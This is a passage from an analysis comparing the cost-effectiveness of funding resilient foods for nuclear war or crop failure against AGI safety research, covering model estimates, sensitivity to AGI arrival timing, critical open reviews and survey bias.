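| Loss of humanity's long-term potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss avoided by preparing | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of long-term potential from such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |

The estimate for AGI safety assumed that about 500 researchers would be working on the problem by the time it mattered, at $6 million per career, or $3 billion in total. In this estimate, doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. The comparison was between resilient foods and the next dollar spent on AGI safety after that $3 billion.

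| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Times as cost-effective as AGI safety: survey version | Times as cost-effective as AGI safety: Sandberg's version | Chance that resilient foods are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar at the time of the study | 400 | 100 | 98% and 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 10 | 92% and 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 4 | 84% and 93% |

The estimated return on the first dollar is so high because the model assumes logarithmic returns and less than $1 million had been spent on resilient foods. The last row is more relevant to a funder considering a large programme.

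Denkenberger and colleagues recommended spending most of the roughly $100 million within a few years, then smaller amounts to maintain preparedness. A nuclear war could happen at any time, and much of the expertise already exists. For example, biofuel engineers know how to turn plant fibre into sugar. Denkenberger and colleagues thought there were arguments both for funding AGI safety now and for waiting.

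Preparing one year sooner would raise the value of the long-term future by an estimated 0.2% in the survey version and 0.008% in Sandberg's. Multiplying the average inputs gives almost the same results. In the survey version, about 0.08 percentage points come from nuclear war and 0.12 from smaller food shortages. Sandberg thought these shortages would do almost no lasting damage, which explains much of the 25-fold difference between the two estimates. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on guesses about whether civilisation would recover.

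The study doesn't model the arrival of AGI year by year, although the authors expected AGI to make preparation for food shortages irrelevant, either by killing everyone or by providing much better technology. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, 20 years of useful preparation shrink to an expected 8.6 years, and 75 years shrink to 10. The ratio for the 100 millionth dollar then falls from 6 to about 2.6 in the 20-year case, and from 4 to about 0.5 in the 75-year case.

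Other changes since 2022 raise the ratios again. If donors eventually spend $30 billion on AGI safety instead of $3 billion, logarithmic returns make the last dollar worth a tenth as much, and the ratios rise to about 26 and 5. But the study put the long-term loss from AGI at only about 5%. An estimate of 20% would lower the ratios to about 7 and 1.4, which are close to the original results only because large corrections happen to cancel out.

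The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, commissioned three reviews of the published study and posted them with its preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. The reviewers rated the study 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The most critical one found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

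The same reviewer objected that the study didn't discount future costs or benefits. The reviewer also objected that it didn't compare either cause with doing nothing, so resilient foods could look good only because the model made AGI safety look bad. The authors replied that they had wanted to show that resilient foods deserved funding, not to take money away from AGI safety. They agreed that discounting deserved further work.

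The survey is also weak evidence. Only eight of 32 researchers replied. Four of the eight had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on resilient foods and ran the survey, and two were authors of the study. The authors acknowledged that this could bias the results. They also found that three to five important inputs had to be at their pessimistic ends before AGI safety was the better use of the first dollar. The reviewer pointed out that this test works only if the authors chose those pessimistic ends correctly.

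An outside estimate is much less favourable. *Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* put the cost of pilot projects for producing resilient foods quickly at about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point cut in existential risk, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. In their reply to the reviewers, Denkenberger and his colleagues gave a figure equivalent to about $2 million for the same reduction. The midpoint of their range for AGI safety is about $220 million, so by the outside estimate the two causes are roughly equally cost-effective.

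If that is right, w is close to 1 and the funder can start from the base split of $52 million for research, $34 million for capacity and $14 million in reserve. If w were 4, as in Sandberg's version for the 100 millionth dollar, research would get about $6 million. No later model seems to compare resilience with alignment research year by year, so a funder has to combine estimates like these with its own view of when AI will arrive.
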